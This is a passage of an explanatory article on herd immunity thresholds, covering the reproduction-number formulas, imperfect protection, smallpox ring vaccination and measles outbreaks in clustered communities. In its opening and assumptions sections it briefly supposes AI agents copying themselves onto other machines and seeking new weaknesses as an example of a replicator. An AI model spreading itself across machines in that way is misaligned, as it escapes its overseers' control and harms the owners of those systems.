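# Herd immunity thresholds and how partial protection stops things that copy themselves

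## How a threshold arises from the reproduction number

Herd immunity is the protection a population has against an infectious disease when enough of its members are immune. An infected person can pass the disease only to people who are susceptible to it, so each case causes fewer new cases as immunity becomes more common. Once the immune fraction of the population passes a level called the herd immunity threshold, each case causes fewer than one new case on average and the disease dies out. Vaccination programmes can therefore end the spread of a disease without reaching everyone, and people who are too young or too ill to be vaccinated benefit from the immunity of those around them.

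The same arithmetic applies to any replicator, meaning anything that spreads by making copies of itself in new hosts, including computer worms, self-forwarding emails and AI agents that copy themselves onto other machines. A host is the person, machine or AI agent that the replicator infects. Herd immunity implies that securing 80% of the machines in a network may be enough to stop a replicator from spreading. Weakest-link reasoning, which is common in computer security, would still count that network as insecure, because it holds that a system is only as safe as its least protected member. Deriving the threshold shows what conditions determine which reasoning holds for a given replicator.

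### From contacts to a threshold

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of hosts that one infected host infects when no host has any protection. *Herd immunity* (Ashby and Best, 2021) describes it as the product of three averages: the number of susceptible hosts an infected host meets per unit of time, the chance that a meeting transmits the infection, and how long the host stays infectious. If an infected person meets ten susceptible people a day on average, infects 5% of them and stays infectious for eight days, R0 is 10 × 0.05 × 8 = 4. R0 therefore depends on the population as well as the pathogen, so the same virus can have a higher R0 in a crowded city than in scattered villages.

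The effective reproduction number, R, is the same average under the protection and countermeasures in place. One countermeasure is removal, meaning anything that ends a host's infectious period, whether by recovery, isolation or, for a machine, cleaning or shutdown. If doctors isolate the person in the example after four days instead of eight, R falls from 4 to 2 even if no one is immune.

Now let a fraction v of the hosts be immune, and let mixing be even, so that every host is equally likely to meet every other and immune hosts are scattered at random. An infected host still has the R0 contacts that would have transmitted the infection, but a share v of them fall on immune hosts and come to nothing. What is left is

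R = R0(1 − v).

Case numbers shrink when R is below 1, which requires R0(1 − v) < 1. Dividing by R0 gives 1 − v < 1/R0. In other words, susceptible hosts must make up less than 1/R0 of the population. Rearranging once more gives the condition on the immune fraction:

v > 1 − 1/R0.

The right-hand side is the herd immunity threshold. *Herd Immunity*, by Fine, Eames and Heymann, illustrates it with an infection whose R0 is 4. In a fully susceptible population, one case leads to four and then to sixteen. If three quarters of the population are immune, three of the four contacts don't lead to infection, so each case produces one more and the number of cases stays level. The threshold is therefore 75%.

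Small departures from that figure have large effects. With 70% immune, R is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, and 100 cases grow to 120, then 144, and reach more than 600 by the tenth generation. With 80% immune, R is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, and 100 cases fall to 80, then 64, and reach about 11 by the tenth generation.

The share of hosts that can safely go without protection is 1/R0, which is a half at an R0 of 2, a tenth at 10 and a twentieth at 20. Ashby and Best give an R0 of around 2 to 4 for Covid-19, with a threshold of 50–75%, and 12 to 18 for measles, with a threshold of 92–94%.

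Coverage below the threshold still makes an epidemic smaller. *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics* (Kermack and McKendrick, 1927) gives an equation for an epidemic's final size, −ln(1 − p) = Rp, where p is the share of susceptible hosts who catch the infection before the epidemic ends and R is the reproduction number at the start. With nobody immune and R = 4, p is 98%. With 70% immune and R = 1.2, p is 31%, or about 9% of the whole population. Kermack and McKendrick also found that when the number of susceptible hosts is only slightly above the limit, the epidemic will be about twice as large as the excess. In the second example, 30% of the population is susceptible, 5 percentage points above the limit of 25%, so this rule of thumb predicts that 10% will be infected, close to the 9% from the equation.

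### What "stopped" means

An R below 1 does not keep infections out. Travellers go on bringing the disease in, and some of them infect others. What changes is that the chains end by themselves. One introduced case infects R others on average, they infect R² between them, and so on, which makes the average size of the chain, counting the first case,

1 + R + R² + R³ + …

Everything after the first term is R times the whole sum. If the sum is T, then T = 1 + RT, so T = 1/(1 − R). At R = 0.8, the average introduction leads to five cases in all.

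Epidemiologists call such a chain a subcritical outbreak. The average is five cases, but individual chains vary widely. If the number of hosts that each case infects follows a Poisson distribution (the standard model for counts of independent chance events), about 45% of introductions end with the first case, while a few run to several dozen. The total burden also depends on how often the infection arrives. At R = 0.8, a hundred introductions a year lead to about 500 cases in a population that has technically stopped the disease. Kermack and McKendrick had already noted that "quite a number of cases might occur" at the threshold, but they classed these as sporadic rather than as a true epidemic.

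There is a strong case for going well past the threshold, because the average number of cases in a chain, 1/(1 − R), grows without limit as R rises toward 1. With an R0 of 4 and 76% of hosts immune, R is 0.96 and the average chain has 25 cases. With 90% immune, R is 0.4 and the average chain has fewer than two.

Vaccination can bring a population to the threshold while the disease is rare, whereas an unchecked epidemic does so at its peak, when the most hosts are infectious. Those hosts go on infecting others as cases fall. With an R0 of 4, 75% of the population has caught the infection by the peak and 98% by the end. Ashby and Best list the belief that herd immunity means few or no cases as a common misconception. Cases can also fall without herd immunity. Some commentators took the decline after the first waves of Covid-19 as proof of herd immunity, although blood tests indicated that in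 most places only about 5–10% of people had caught the virus. Distancing and other restrictions had pushed R below 1 while most people were still susceptible, and cases rose again in late 2020.

Unprotected hosts are safe only as long as the immunity around them lasts. Fine and colleagues stress that people who depend on herd effects remain fully susceptible if exposed. They cite measles and mumps outbreaks among university students who had missed vaccination as children and had avoided the diseases because others were immune. W. W. C. Topley and G. S. Wilson, the British bacteriologists who popularized the term "herd immunity", made the same point in their 1929 textbook. According to Pennington's *Herd immunity* (2021), they held that the English were immune to plague as a herd because plague rats were very rare, but that individuals had this immunity "only so long as they remain within"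 the herd.

A population can also lose herd immunity without anyone leaving. Protection wanes over time, births and migration add susceptible hosts, contact patterns change, and pathogens evolve. In the running example, a fall in immunity from 80% to 70% raises R from 0.8 to 1.2, and an epidemic can then reach the susceptible hosts who had been protected by their neighbours' immunity.

### Imperfect protection

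So far, an immune host has been one that plays no part in transmission at all. Few protections are that good. Let coverage, c, be the fraction of hosts that have received a protection such as a vaccine or a patch, and let efficacy, E, be the fraction by which it cuts a host's contribution to spread. An unprotected host contributes its full share and a protected one contributes 1 − E of it, so the average contribution is 1 − cE and

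R = R0(1 − cE).

Setting R below 1 gives the coverage required:

c > (1 − 1/R0)/E.

If E is smaller than 1 − 1/R0, the required coverage is more than 100%, which is impossible, so the infection keeps spreading even when every host has the protection. With an R0 of 4 and an E of 70%, universal coverage leaves R at 1.2.

| R0 | Herd immunity threshold | Coverage needed if E = 90% | Coverage needed if E = 70% |
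|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 56% | 71% |
| 3 | 67% | 74% | 95% |
| 4 | 75% | 83% | no coverage suffices |
| 8 | 88% | 97% | no coverage suffices |
| 15 | 93% | no coverage suffices | no coverage suffices |

Fine and colleagues define the E in the formula as the reduction in transmission to and from vaccinated people. Vaccine trials usually report a different figure, the protection against falling ill. If a vaccine halves the chance of catching an infection and also halves the infectiousness of those who catch it, a vaccinated person contributes a quarter of the usual transmission and E is 75%. A vaccine that prevented illness but left transmission unchanged would have an E of zero. It might still be worth having, but it would produce no herd immunity at any coverage. Researchers have also worked on malaria vaccines that would not protect the recipient and would only block the parasite's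 development in the mosquito that bites them.

When Ashby and Best wrote at the start of 2021, three Covid-19 vaccines had shown efficacies of up to 90 or 95%, but the trials had chiefly counted symptomatic illness, so those figures did not firmly establish E. The coverage needed depends heavily on E. For an R0 of 2.8, Freiberger and Thomas (2023) calculate in *R and herd immunity* that a vaccine that makes 95% of recipients immune has to reach 67% of the population, while one that makes 70% immune has to reach 91%.

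A new variant can change such a calculation. British authorities had just identified one that they labelled VUI 202012/01, later renamed Alpha. Ashby and Best reported that it appeared significantly more transmissible, though apparently not different enough to defeat existing immunity or vaccines. Suppose, for illustration, that such a variant raises R0 from 2.8 to 4, the top of their range. The required coverage rises to 79% for the 95% vaccine, which is difficult but conceivable, and to 107% for the 70% vaccine, which is impossible. At an R0 of 4, vaccination alone can reach the threshold only if E is at least 75%, and researchers cannot determine that from a trial that counts only illness. Ashby and Best thought that herd immunity might be possible later in 2021, but the virus kept circulating as later variants spread faster still and partly escaped existing immunity.

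The formula has worked better for animals. Field studies put the R0 of peste des petits ruminants, a viral disease of sheep and goats, between 4.0 and 6.9, which implies a threshold of 75–86%. The disease appeared in Morocco in 2008. According to *Modelling the Dynamics of Post-Vaccination Immunity Rate*, the veterinary services vaccinated more than 20 million animals that autumn, 85% of the national stock, and detected no outbreak after that first campaign ended. Yet in a survey the following March, only 69% of the animals had antibodies, which is below the calculated threshold. Perhaps R0 was lower in Moroccan flocks than in the flocks behind the estimates, or the blood test missed some immune animals. The campaign is good evidence that partial coverage can be enough, but it also suggests that the computed percentage should not be taken as accurate to within a few points.

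### Where the idea came from

The concept of herd immunity is older than the formula for its threshold. In 1923 Topley and Wilson, in *The Spread of Bacterial Infection. The Problem of Herd-Immunity*, proposed to study immunity "as an attribute of a herd", separately from the immunity of an individual. They had vaccinated mice against a gut bacterium, housed them with unvaccinated mice in varying proportions, and moved infected mice from cage to cage so that each group ran a similar risk. Vaccinated mice were better protected when their companions were also vaccinated. The infection killed none of the mice in a cage of 30 vaccinated mice, but in a cage where half were vaccinated it killed 40% of the vaccinated mice and 67% of the unvaccinated ones.

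Topley and Wilson had little evidence and called their own conclusions tentative. The infection never took hold in the cages with one third and two thirds vaccinated, so the experiment could not show how the outcome changed with the proportion immune. They did not offer a threshold either. Their lasting contribution was to ask how best to distribute a fixed total quantity of resistance to prevent an epidemic. It could make some individuals highly resistant and leave the others fully susceptible, or give everyone some resistance.

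When hosts mix evenly, R = R0(1 − cE), so coverage (c) and efficacy (E) affect R only through their product. Complete protection for 80% of hosts therefore gives the same R as 80% protection for all of them.

For decades writers credited Topley and Wilson with coining "herd immunity". Fine still did so in *The spread of bacterial infection, the problem of herd immunity*, an appreciation of their paper. Wilson had told him that the phrase came up in a conversation over tea. Historians have since found earlier uses. Robertson (2025), in *The great balancing debate*, reports research tracing the term to American veterinary scientists writing about contagious abortion in cattle in the 1910s. *Of Mice and Schoolchildren* (2021) places its origin among veterinary scientists in the late nineteenth century.

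Kermack and McKendrick, working in Edinburgh, derived the threshold in 1927. They showed that an epidemic can end before it runs out of susceptible people and without the germ losing its virulence, which were the two common explanations at the time. In the simplest version of their model, each infected person causes new infections at a rate κx, where x is the density of susceptible people and κ the infectivity, and recovers or dies at a rate l. Infections grow while κx is greater than l and decline once x drops below l/κ. In modern terms, R is κx/l, and the turning point is R = 1. The resulting curve roughly fit weekly plague deaths in Bombay in 1905–06, though they warned that the outbreak strictly met none of their assumptions.

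Their threshold was a population density, and it did not become a vaccination target until the 1970s. Fine credits Gordon Smith with hinting at the solution in 1970 and Klaus Dietz with setting it out in 1975. By then, the smallpox eradication campaign had made the question practically important.

The term "herd immunity" has a mixed history and several meanings. Fine and colleagues found that some authors use it for the proportion of a population that is immune. Others use it only for the immune proportion above which incidence should decline. Still others mean a pattern of immunity that should keep a new infection from invading, which depends on where the immune individuals are as well as how many there are. Most uses also imply that immune neighbours lower the risk to susceptible individuals, an effect called indirect protection or herd effect.

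A population can have herd immunity in one sense of the term but not in another. If 40% of a population is immune to an infection with an R0 of 4, it has a herd immunity of 40% when the term means the proportion who are immune. It has not reached the herd immunity threshold, because R is 2.4, which is still above 1. Susceptible members nonetheless get some indirect protection, because immunity in the population has lowered R from 4 to 2.4.

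The different senses of herd immunity caused confusion in 2020. Robertson describes how some scientists used the term for the way the Covid-19 pandemic would naturally recede, while others, including the head of the World Health Organization, insisted that it was a concept for vaccination. In *Herd immunity to endemic diseases*, Robertson, Heriot and Jamrozik argue for reviving an older use, in which herd immunity helps bring a population and a changing respiratory virus into a lasting balance without eliminating the virus. Ashby and Best would keep the term for the threshold. The threshold also matters for whether partial protection can stop a replicator, which depends on whether R falls below 1.

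### The conditions behind the formula

Researchers disagree about how far to trust the simple threshold. Ashby and Best call it "remarkably accurate" as a guide for vaccination programmes. Fine and colleagues want programme managers to be wary of it and to aim for 100% coverage, knowing they will never reach it, in the hope of passing the real threshold. They add that models are "just tautologies of their assumptions". The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because the formula works well where its assumptions roughly hold. Four of these assumptions matter most for replicators in general.

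Epidemiologists have argued longest over the assumption of even mixing. As early as 1971, J. P. Fox and colleagues argued that real populations are too varied for simple thresholds. Clusters of unvaccinated people can sustain an outbreak even when average coverage is high. Where a few hosts have very many contacts, though, protecting them first can reduce the number of hosts that need protection.

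The formula also assumes that one host's protection doesn't depend on another's. A vaccinated person stays immune even if their neighbours are unvaccinated. Protection for computers is often narrower. A patch closes one flaw, but it doesn't stop a program that arrives with a valid administrator's password, which may have been stolen from the one unpatched machine. When one host's failure can undo the protection of others, 1 − v no longer measures the fraction of hosts open to infection, and weakest-link reasoning applies again.

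R counts hosts, so keeping it below 1 limits the damage only if each host can hold or do a limited amount. A sick person meets only so many people before recovering, and adds only one case to the total. If a single infected host were a data centre able to run ten thousand copies of a program, a subcritical outbreak of five hosts could still include a very large number of copies.

Finally, the replicator must not gain new ways to infect hosts. The threshold depends on the current values of R0 and E, and evolution can change both. Influenza viruses drift enough to require a new vaccine each year, and occasionally strains recombine into one to which the population has little or no immunity. Every infection is another opportunity for such a change, which is one reason Ashby and Best give against letting Covid-19 spread to build up immunity. A virus has few of these opportunities in short subcritical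 chains, and its mutations are random. A replicator that could deliberately search for new weaknesses would need fewer infections to find one, and each weakness it found would lower E for every host that shared it.

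## Smallpox: eradication without universal vaccination

Smallpox is the only human disease ever eradicated. It was a viral infection that covered the skin in pus-filled blisters and, in much of Asia, killed about a third of those who caught it. The World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified eradication programme in 1967, the last natural case occurred in October 1977, and the WHO's member states declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Many people in the affected countries were still unvaccinated when transmission stopped. Meltzer, Damon and colleagues (2001), in *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon*, put vaccination coverage at 51% when the disease disappeared from Mali and 66% when it disappeared from Sierra Leone, which had recently had the highest incidence in the world.

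Two of the conditions behind the threshold formula held well for smallpox. The virus never evolved a way around the vaccine, and each patient added only one case to the total. But mixing was very uneven, because smallpox spread mainly within households. This undermined the programme's first strategy of vaccinating a fixed share of the population but made a cheaper strategy possible.

### The 80% target

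The usual estimate of the herd immunity threshold for smallpox, 70–80%, comes from the epidemiologists Roy Anderson and Robert May and corresponds to an R0 of 3.3 to 5. Meltzer and colleagues could not find out how Anderson and May had calculated it, and suggest that the upper figure may have come from a WHO recommendation.

Direct counts of who infected whom give much lower figures. In most of the 20 outbreaks that Meltzer and colleagues examined, each patient infected fewer than two others on average. These counts measure R, though, since many contacts were immune and health workers often intervened. They also run low because a finished outbreak that began with one person always has one fewer transmission than cases, so its average is below one. At a hospital in Meschede, Germany, in 1970, one patient infected 17 others, but the outbreak ended at 20 cases, so the average was 19/20, or 0.95.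 Meltzer and colleagues tried values of 2, 3 and 5 in their own model. A value of 5 gives a threshold of 80%.

The WHO at first asked countries to vaccinate at least 80% of their people, and in some places mass vaccination was enough. Côte d'Ivoire stopped transmission in 1966 with mobile vaccination teams, according to *Western and Central Africa*, a chapter of the WHO's official history of the campaign. Several other former French colonies had few or no cases by then. Their health teams tried to visit every village once every two or three years, and from the early 1960s they had a potent freeze-dried vaccine.

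In India, outbreaks continued even where coverage had apparently reached 80%. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, which draws lessons from smallpox for malaria control, cites a 1969 survey in which more than 95% of the 23 million people in Central Java, Indonesia, had received the vaccine. The province still recorded over 1,700 cases that year, nearly all among people vaccinators had missed.

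Crowding can keep R above 1 at such coverage by raising R0. In rural East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, a larger share of people caught smallpox in villages with tightly packed houses than in villages with scattered ones. If R0 in a crowded district were 7 instead of 5, 80% immunity would leave R at 1.4. Clusters of unvaccinated people can also keep R above 1. The unvaccinated 5% of Central Java's population numbered more than a million, and they probably had far more contact with one another than if they had been scattered at random.

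Coverage figures could also be misleading. Vaccinators seeking high totals returned to easily reached groups, such as schoolchildren, and left others out. Fine and colleagues count this among the important insights of the smallpox programme. Some older vaccines also lost potency in the heat, so a vaccinated person was not necessarily immune.

In 1964 a WHO expert committee raised the vaccination target to 100%. *Mass Vaccination and Surveillance/Containment in the Eradication of Smallpox* (Lane, 2006) reports that the committee assumed smallpox was contagious enough to reach any isolated pocket of susceptible people. This was close to weakest-link reasoning, and critics dismissed the resulting target as impossible.

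### Eastern Nigeria

The alternative to universal vaccination arose from a vaccine shortage. In December 1966 William Foege, an American doctor, was in eastern Nigeria preparing a vaccination campaign for the US Communicable Disease Center (CDC) when a missionary radioed him about a possible outbreak. *A 'herd mentality' can't stop the COVID-19 pandemic* (Akpan, 2020) describes how Foege's team confirmed four cases in one village but had too few doses to vaccinate all the surrounding villages, as the standard protocol required. They instead vaccinated the people most likely to meet the patients. Foege had fought forest fires as a young man, and in *House on Fire* (2011) he recalls that crews learned to stop a fire by separating it from its fuel.

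The outbreak ended after four weeks and 19 cases. Two more outbreaks, of 14 and 5 cases, ended within three weeks once the team had vaccinated household and village contacts. The staff then arranged for clinics and missions to report cases every week, and concentrated on the areas where smallpox was present. By the end of June 1967, six months after the work began, transmission in the Eastern Region appeared to have stopped. Vaccinators had reached 750,000 of its 12 million inhabitants, or about 6%. Vaccinating the same number of people at random would have reduced R by only about 6%.

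That comparison overstates the effect of containment. Earlier outbreaks had usually begun near the region's northern border and moved south. The area of the first outbreaks had recorded no epidemic since 1950, although few people away from the roads had been vaccinated. In much of the region, R may already have been near or below 1. Many of the 750,000 doses also went to people with no known link to a case. Teams ran mass campaigns in and around Enugu, the regional capital and last remaining focus of infection, and in the town of Abakaliki, where they vaccinated 46,500 people within a week. Civil war then interrupted the programme, leaving staff little time to confirm the result.

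The outbreak in Abakaliki was evidence against relying on mass vaccination alone. According to Lane, a sample survey found that the campaign had effectively vaccinated 88% of the town, above even the upper estimate of the threshold. Three months later, a smallpox outbreak there caused 33 cases. Thompson and Foege (1968), in *Faith Tabernacle Smallpox Epidemic*, traced it to a small religious group that had refused vaccination. The town's high average coverage had not protected this group, whose members were nearly all susceptible. But 33 cases in a town of about 31,000 is also what one would expect if the rest of the population was above the threshold.

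### How containment worked

In June 1968 Foege proposed that the whole region prioritize detecting and containing outbreaks. Every country with smallpox except Nigeria adopted the plan the following month, and Nigeria used it in areas that had finished mass vaccination.

The first task was to find cases. Official reports in Nigeria captured only about 5% of them, so teams showed people in markets and schools photographs of patients and asked whether anyone had seen the disease. Across nine countries, active searches found 5% of known cases in the first half of 1968 and 67% in October. In India, up to 150,000 field workers went from village to village, and officials offered a reward for reporting a case, raising it from 25 to 100 rupees as the disease grew rarer.

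The team then isolated the patient, usually at home. Families had often hidden patients because smallpox hospitals had poor food and no effective treatment, and people saw admission as a death sentence. Programme staff could hire guards to stay at the house day and night until the patient's scabs fell off, according to *Smallpox*.

Workers next identified and vaccinated everyone who had been near the patient since the illness began, sometimes staying overnight to reach people who had been at market or in distant fields. Vaccination within about three days of exposure could still prevent the disease. Someone then watched these contacts and isolated any who developed early symptoms.

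Finally, the team vaccinated the contacts of those contacts. This second ring guarded against failed vaccinations and infected people the team had overlooked. It often included the whole village and could extend to every village within 5 km.

Parts of the method were much older. The British doctor C. W. Dixon coined the term "ring vaccination" after stopping an outbreak in Tripolitania, in present-day Libya, shortly after the Second World War. The English town of Leicester had introduced prompt notification, isolation and quarantine in 1877, according to Sharma, Sharma and Singh (2024) in *Etymologia*. Only 50–60% of Leicester's population were vaccinated when smallpox struck in 1892–93, and 0.2% of the town caught it, compared with 1.9% of Sheffield five years earlier. The towns may have differed in other ways, such as past exposure, so the comparison is only suggestive.

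### Why a dose near a case does more

Suppose smallpox with an R0 of 4 reaches a city of 100,000 people, none of them immune. To bring R down to 0.8 with a perfect vaccine given at random, the city must vaccinate 80,000 people.

Now suppose that each patient can infect only 50 identifiable contacts, and that isolating the patient and vaccinating those 50 prevents 80% of the infections. Each case then leads to 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 others, the same R as before. An introduction then causes five cases on average, so containing it takes about 250 doses. If the city gave those 250 doses to people at random, they would protect 0.25% of each patient's contacts and R would be 3.99.

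The difference arises because the contacts of a case face a much higher risk than other people. In Sheffield's 1887–88 epidemic, 58.6% of unvaccinated people who lived with a patient caught smallpox, compared with 7.5% of unvaccinated people in the general population.

The example assumes that the team finds every case. If it finds only a fraction f of cases, and prevents a fraction e of the infections that each of these would have caused, then

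R = R0(1 − fe).

This is the formula for imperfect protection, with the share of cases found replacing the share of people vaccinated. With an R0 of 4, fe must exceed 75%. A team that finds 70% of cases will fail even if it prevents every infection from them, because the cases it misses keep R at 1.2. Containment can work while most people remain unvaccinated, but only if teams miss very few cases.

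The saving also shrinks as cases become more common. A thousand simultaneous cases in one city could require 50,000 doses and a thousand investigations. Foege therefore wanted the intensive searches to begin in September and October, when smallpox in West Africa was at its seasonal low. A 1968 study found that even in a heavily infected district of India, no more than 1% of villages had smallpox at any one time.

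### The features that gave teams time

Smallpox was unusually easy to trace. Villagers could recognize its rash from a photograph, and patients did not become infectious until about three days after the fever began, when most were too ill to travel. The disease usually spread through prolonged face-to-face contact. Researchers who placed culture plates around hospital patients detected the virus only within six feet. The last person to catch smallpox naturally, Ali Maow Maalin, had contact with 161 people, none of whom developed the disease, although at least 12 were unvaccinated.

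Smallpox also passed slowly from one generation of cases to the next. Symptoms appeared about two weeks after infection, so the vaccine could take effect before a newly infected person became ill. Protection lasted for years. Smallpox also had no animal host from which it could return to humans, whereas an earlier campaign to eradicate yellow fever had failed because that virus also lives in other primates.

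The disease could still spread quickly, especially in hospitals. *Transmission patterns of smallpox* reviewed 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America after 1945. In one, the initial R was 11, and 134 people fell ill within three generations. But the median outbreak had only four cases, and in 31% of the outbreaks the first patient infected nobody.

Because smallpox spread slowly, teams that missed an outbreak usually got a second chance to contain it. In March 1970, after six months in which no country in West and Central Africa had reported smallpox, searchers discovered a focus of infection that had persisted in northern Nigeria. The region's last known case occurred only two months later, so missing this focus did not undo the regional effort. A focus that nobody ever found could still have reinfected other countries, so the worldwide programme had to succeed everywhere.

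### Rings and background immunity

Some people in the programme thought containment was so effective that mass vaccination should stop. Henderson (2013), who had led the WHO's campaign, agreed that limited measures could contain outbreaks quickly. But he argued against ending mass vaccination, pointing out that many countries had eliminated smallpox before 1967.

The West African record does not show how much each strategy contributed. By June 1968, before the change of plan, teams had vaccinated about 40 million people, or 35% of the region's population. Reported cases had fallen from 4,071 in the first five months of 1967 to 2,312 in the same months of 1968. Vaccination then sped up, and teams vaccinated another 33 million people in 1969. Surveys of five areas in 1968–69 found vaccination scars on 82% of people. Others were immune because they had survived smallpox, and in northern Nigeria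 about a quarter of those surveyed had facial pockmarks.

The best evidence for ring vaccination comes from places that had seen little mass vaccination. In Sierra Leone, 7 of 13 districts were free of smallpox before their mass campaigns were due to start. In West Java, one district used containment alone, a second combined it with mass vaccination, and a third began with mass vaccination, then switched to containment. Lane writes that the outcome convinced the Indonesian authorities that containment was superior. But he gives no case counts, and three districts are too few to rule out other explanations.

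It may be impossible to divide the credit, because the two effects multiply. If a fraction v of people are immune, and containment prevents a fraction fe of the remaining infections, then

R = R0(1 − v)(1 − fe).

If R0 is 4, half the population is immune, and containment prevents 60% of the remaining infections, R is 4 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. Immunity alone would leave R at 2 and containment alone at 1.6, so smallpox would have kept spreading with only one of them.

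*Containing Ebola at the Source with Ring Vaccination* finds, using a model, that ring vaccination can contain an Ebola outbreak if R would otherwise be at most 1.6, or at most 1.8 if cases are detected quickly and coverage in the rings is high. Above that, ring vaccination must be combined with either faster hospital care and limits on travel, or mass vaccination within 20 km of the first case.

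The argument over smallpox resumed in 2002, when American officials were planning for a deliberate release of the virus into a population that had largely lost its immunity. Kaplan and colleagues concluded from a mathematical model that mass vaccination would work better than containment. Lane objected to their assumptions that tracers would find only half of all contacts, that isolation would not fully stop transmission and that patients would infect others before showing symptoms. He said none of these matched experience in the field, and cited several models that favoured containment and had assumptions closer to the historical record. With no background immunity and an R0 of 4, containment would have to prevent more than 75% of infections by itself, which would be very unlikely if tracers reached only half the contacts.

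## Measles: why a high average coverage can fail

Measles is much harder to contain than smallpox was. The virus travels through the air, and people can catch it by being in a room where a patient has been. With an R0 of 15, tracing and isolation would have to prevent more than 93% of infections to stop measles in a population with no immunity. Health authorities therefore rely on vaccinating almost everyone in advance, and usually aim for 95%. In the United States, 92.4% of kindergartners were vaccinated in the 2025–26 school year, which is close to that target, but the country still had nearly 7,000 cases in 2026.

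### The 95% target

Measles usually has an R0 of 12 to 18, which gives a herd immunity threshold of 92–94%. Vaccine coverage has to be higher still because the vaccine sometimes fails. According to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC, 2026), the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine is 97% effective after two doses and 93% effective after one. The coverage needed is the threshold divided by the vaccine's effectiveness.

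| R0 | Herd immunity threshold | Coverage needed, two doses | Coverage needed, one dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 91.7% | 94.5% | 98.6% |
| 15 | 93.3% | 96.2% | no coverage suffices |
| 18 | 94.4% | 97.4% | no coverage suffices |

One dose is therefore not enough over most of the R0 range, even if everyone gets it. Two doses at 95% coverage make 92% of people immune, which is enough only if R0 is below about 12.7. The 95% target is a round number near the low end of the coverage the formula requires.

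Coverage that high has nevertheless worked, and so has slightly lower coverage. In the United Kingdom, where Ashby and Best give an R0 of 15, vaccine uptake reached 93% in 1992. There had been between 200,000 and 800,000 cases a year before vaccination, but there were never more than 500 a year in the ten years after 1992. By the formula, 93% uptake of a 97% effective vaccine should have left R at about 1.5. One likely reason it was lower is that most adults had already had measles, so the population as a whole was more immune than its young children. Uptake then fell to 80% by 2004, after false claims that the vaccine caused autism, and outbreaks returned.

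R0 is much less certain than the usual range of 12 to 18 suggests. *Estimating the basic reproduction number of measles in low-and middle-income settings* fitted a transmission model to 172 surveys of measles antibodies from 57 countries. The estimates ran from 0.93 to 147, and fewer than 13% of the surveys had a median estimate in the usual range. A review of measles in healthcare settings, *Guarding the gatekeepers*, found published values from 1.4 to 770. Some of this variation is real, since crowding and contact patterns differ between places, but researchers also have no standard method for estimating R0. The extreme values are hard to believe. If R0 were below 1, measles could not sustain itself even without a vaccine. If it were above 33, a vaccine that is 97% effective could not stop measles even if everyone received it.

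### Two groups with the same average

Uncertainty about R0 matters less than the assumption that immune people are scattered evenly. Take a population of 100,000 and an R0 of 15, so that the threshold is 93.3%. Suppose 95,000 people belong to a group in which 97% are immune, and the other 5,000 belong to a community in which 37% are. The average immunity is

0.95 × 97% + 0.05 × 37% = 94%,

which is above the threshold. If everyone mixed evenly, R would be 15 × 0.06 = 0.9 and measles could not spread for long.

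If the two groups never meet, each has its own R. In the large group, R is 15 × 0.03 = 0.45, and an introduced case leads to a chain of fewer than two cases on average. In the small group, R is 15 × 0.63, or about 9.5, and an unchecked epidemic would infect nearly all of the 3,150 susceptible people. The small group makes up 5% of the population but includes more than half of the susceptible people.

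Real communities mix only partly with each other. Suppose that everyone has a share of their contacts within their own group and the rest with people drawn at random from the whole population. R is then an average over the mix of cases from the different groups that an outbreak settles into. The final-size equation, extended to two groups, gives the number of people infected if nobody intervenes.

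| Contacts reserved for own group | R | Cases in the small community | Cases in the large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9 | no epidemic | no epidemic |
| 10% | 1.5 | 1,980 | 960 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 3,130 | 880 |
| 90% | 8.6 | 3,150 | 230 |
| 100% | 9.5 in the small community | 3,150 | 0 |

R passes 1 once people reserve just over 2% of their contacts for their own group. A little separation is enough here because R was already 0.9 with even mixing, and a population further above the herd immunity threshold could tolerate more. But a 2% preference is very small, since nearly everyone sees more of their own family, school and congregation than of strangers.

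More contact between the two groups lowers R, because more of the small community's contacts are with immune people, but it also carries more infections into the large group. Those infections start only short chains of transmission, since immunity in the large group keeps R there well below 1, but thousands of cases in the small community can start many such chains. When 90% of contacts are reserved for people's own group, about 93% of all cases occur in the small community.

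Isolation also delays the arrival of the virus, so a susceptible community can go for years without measles and seem to be safe.

### Canada

The Canadian outbreak began in New Brunswick in October 2024. According to Global News' *Canada’s 2-year measles outbreak officially over* (2026), it grew to 6,417 cases, 89% of them in Ontario, Alberta and Manitoba. Statistics Canada had reported measles coverage of 90% or more in most places between 2017 and 2021, but some areas and schools were far below that. The New York Sun's *America at Risk of Losing Measles Elimination Status* (2025) cites regions where only 68% of children under two had been vaccinated. If a whole community had that coverage, R would be about 5 at an R0 of 15.

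Ontario offers the clearest evidence of where the virus spread. UA.News' *Ontario recorded 2,377 measles cases* gives a third-hand summary of a study in *The BMJ* covering the 49 weeks to October 2025. About 90% of the province's cases occurred in communities with historically low vaccination rates, with limited spread beyond them. That leaves roughly 240 cases among everyone else in a province of about 16 million people. The 90% is close to the 93% in the worked example partly by luck, since nobody fitted the example to Ontario, but clustering does predict this pattern.

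The affected communities also had close social ties with others in the United States, Mexico and elsewhere. Laboratories later found the Ontario strain in both countries and in the Netherlands. Some members of these communities may mix more with people in a town in another country than with people in the nearest Canadian city, and a provincial or national average does not describe vaccination coverage among the people they mix with.

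The Government of Canada predicted much of this in its *Rapid risk assessment* (2024). It expected major impacts in health care settings and under-vaccinated communities, and expected outbreaks outside high-risk settings to be limited in size and generations of transmission. *Epidemiological review on the resurgence of measles outbreaks in Canada* counted 80 outbreaks and 7,455 cases in the 26 years after the country eliminated measles in 1998. More than half of the cases came from the 2025 outbreak, so the other 79 outbreaks averaged fewer than 50 cases each, which is consistent with the government's prediction.

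The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Multi-jurisdictional Measles Outbreak is Over* (2026) announced the end of the outbreak on 19 October 2026, more than two months after the last linked case. The agency credits tracing, better monitoring and wider access to vaccination. An outbreak in a cluster can also end because the virus has infected most of the susceptible people there, and case counts alone can't distinguish the two explanations. If such infections account for much of the decline, the same communities will become vulnerable again as children are born and go unvaccinated.

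### The United States

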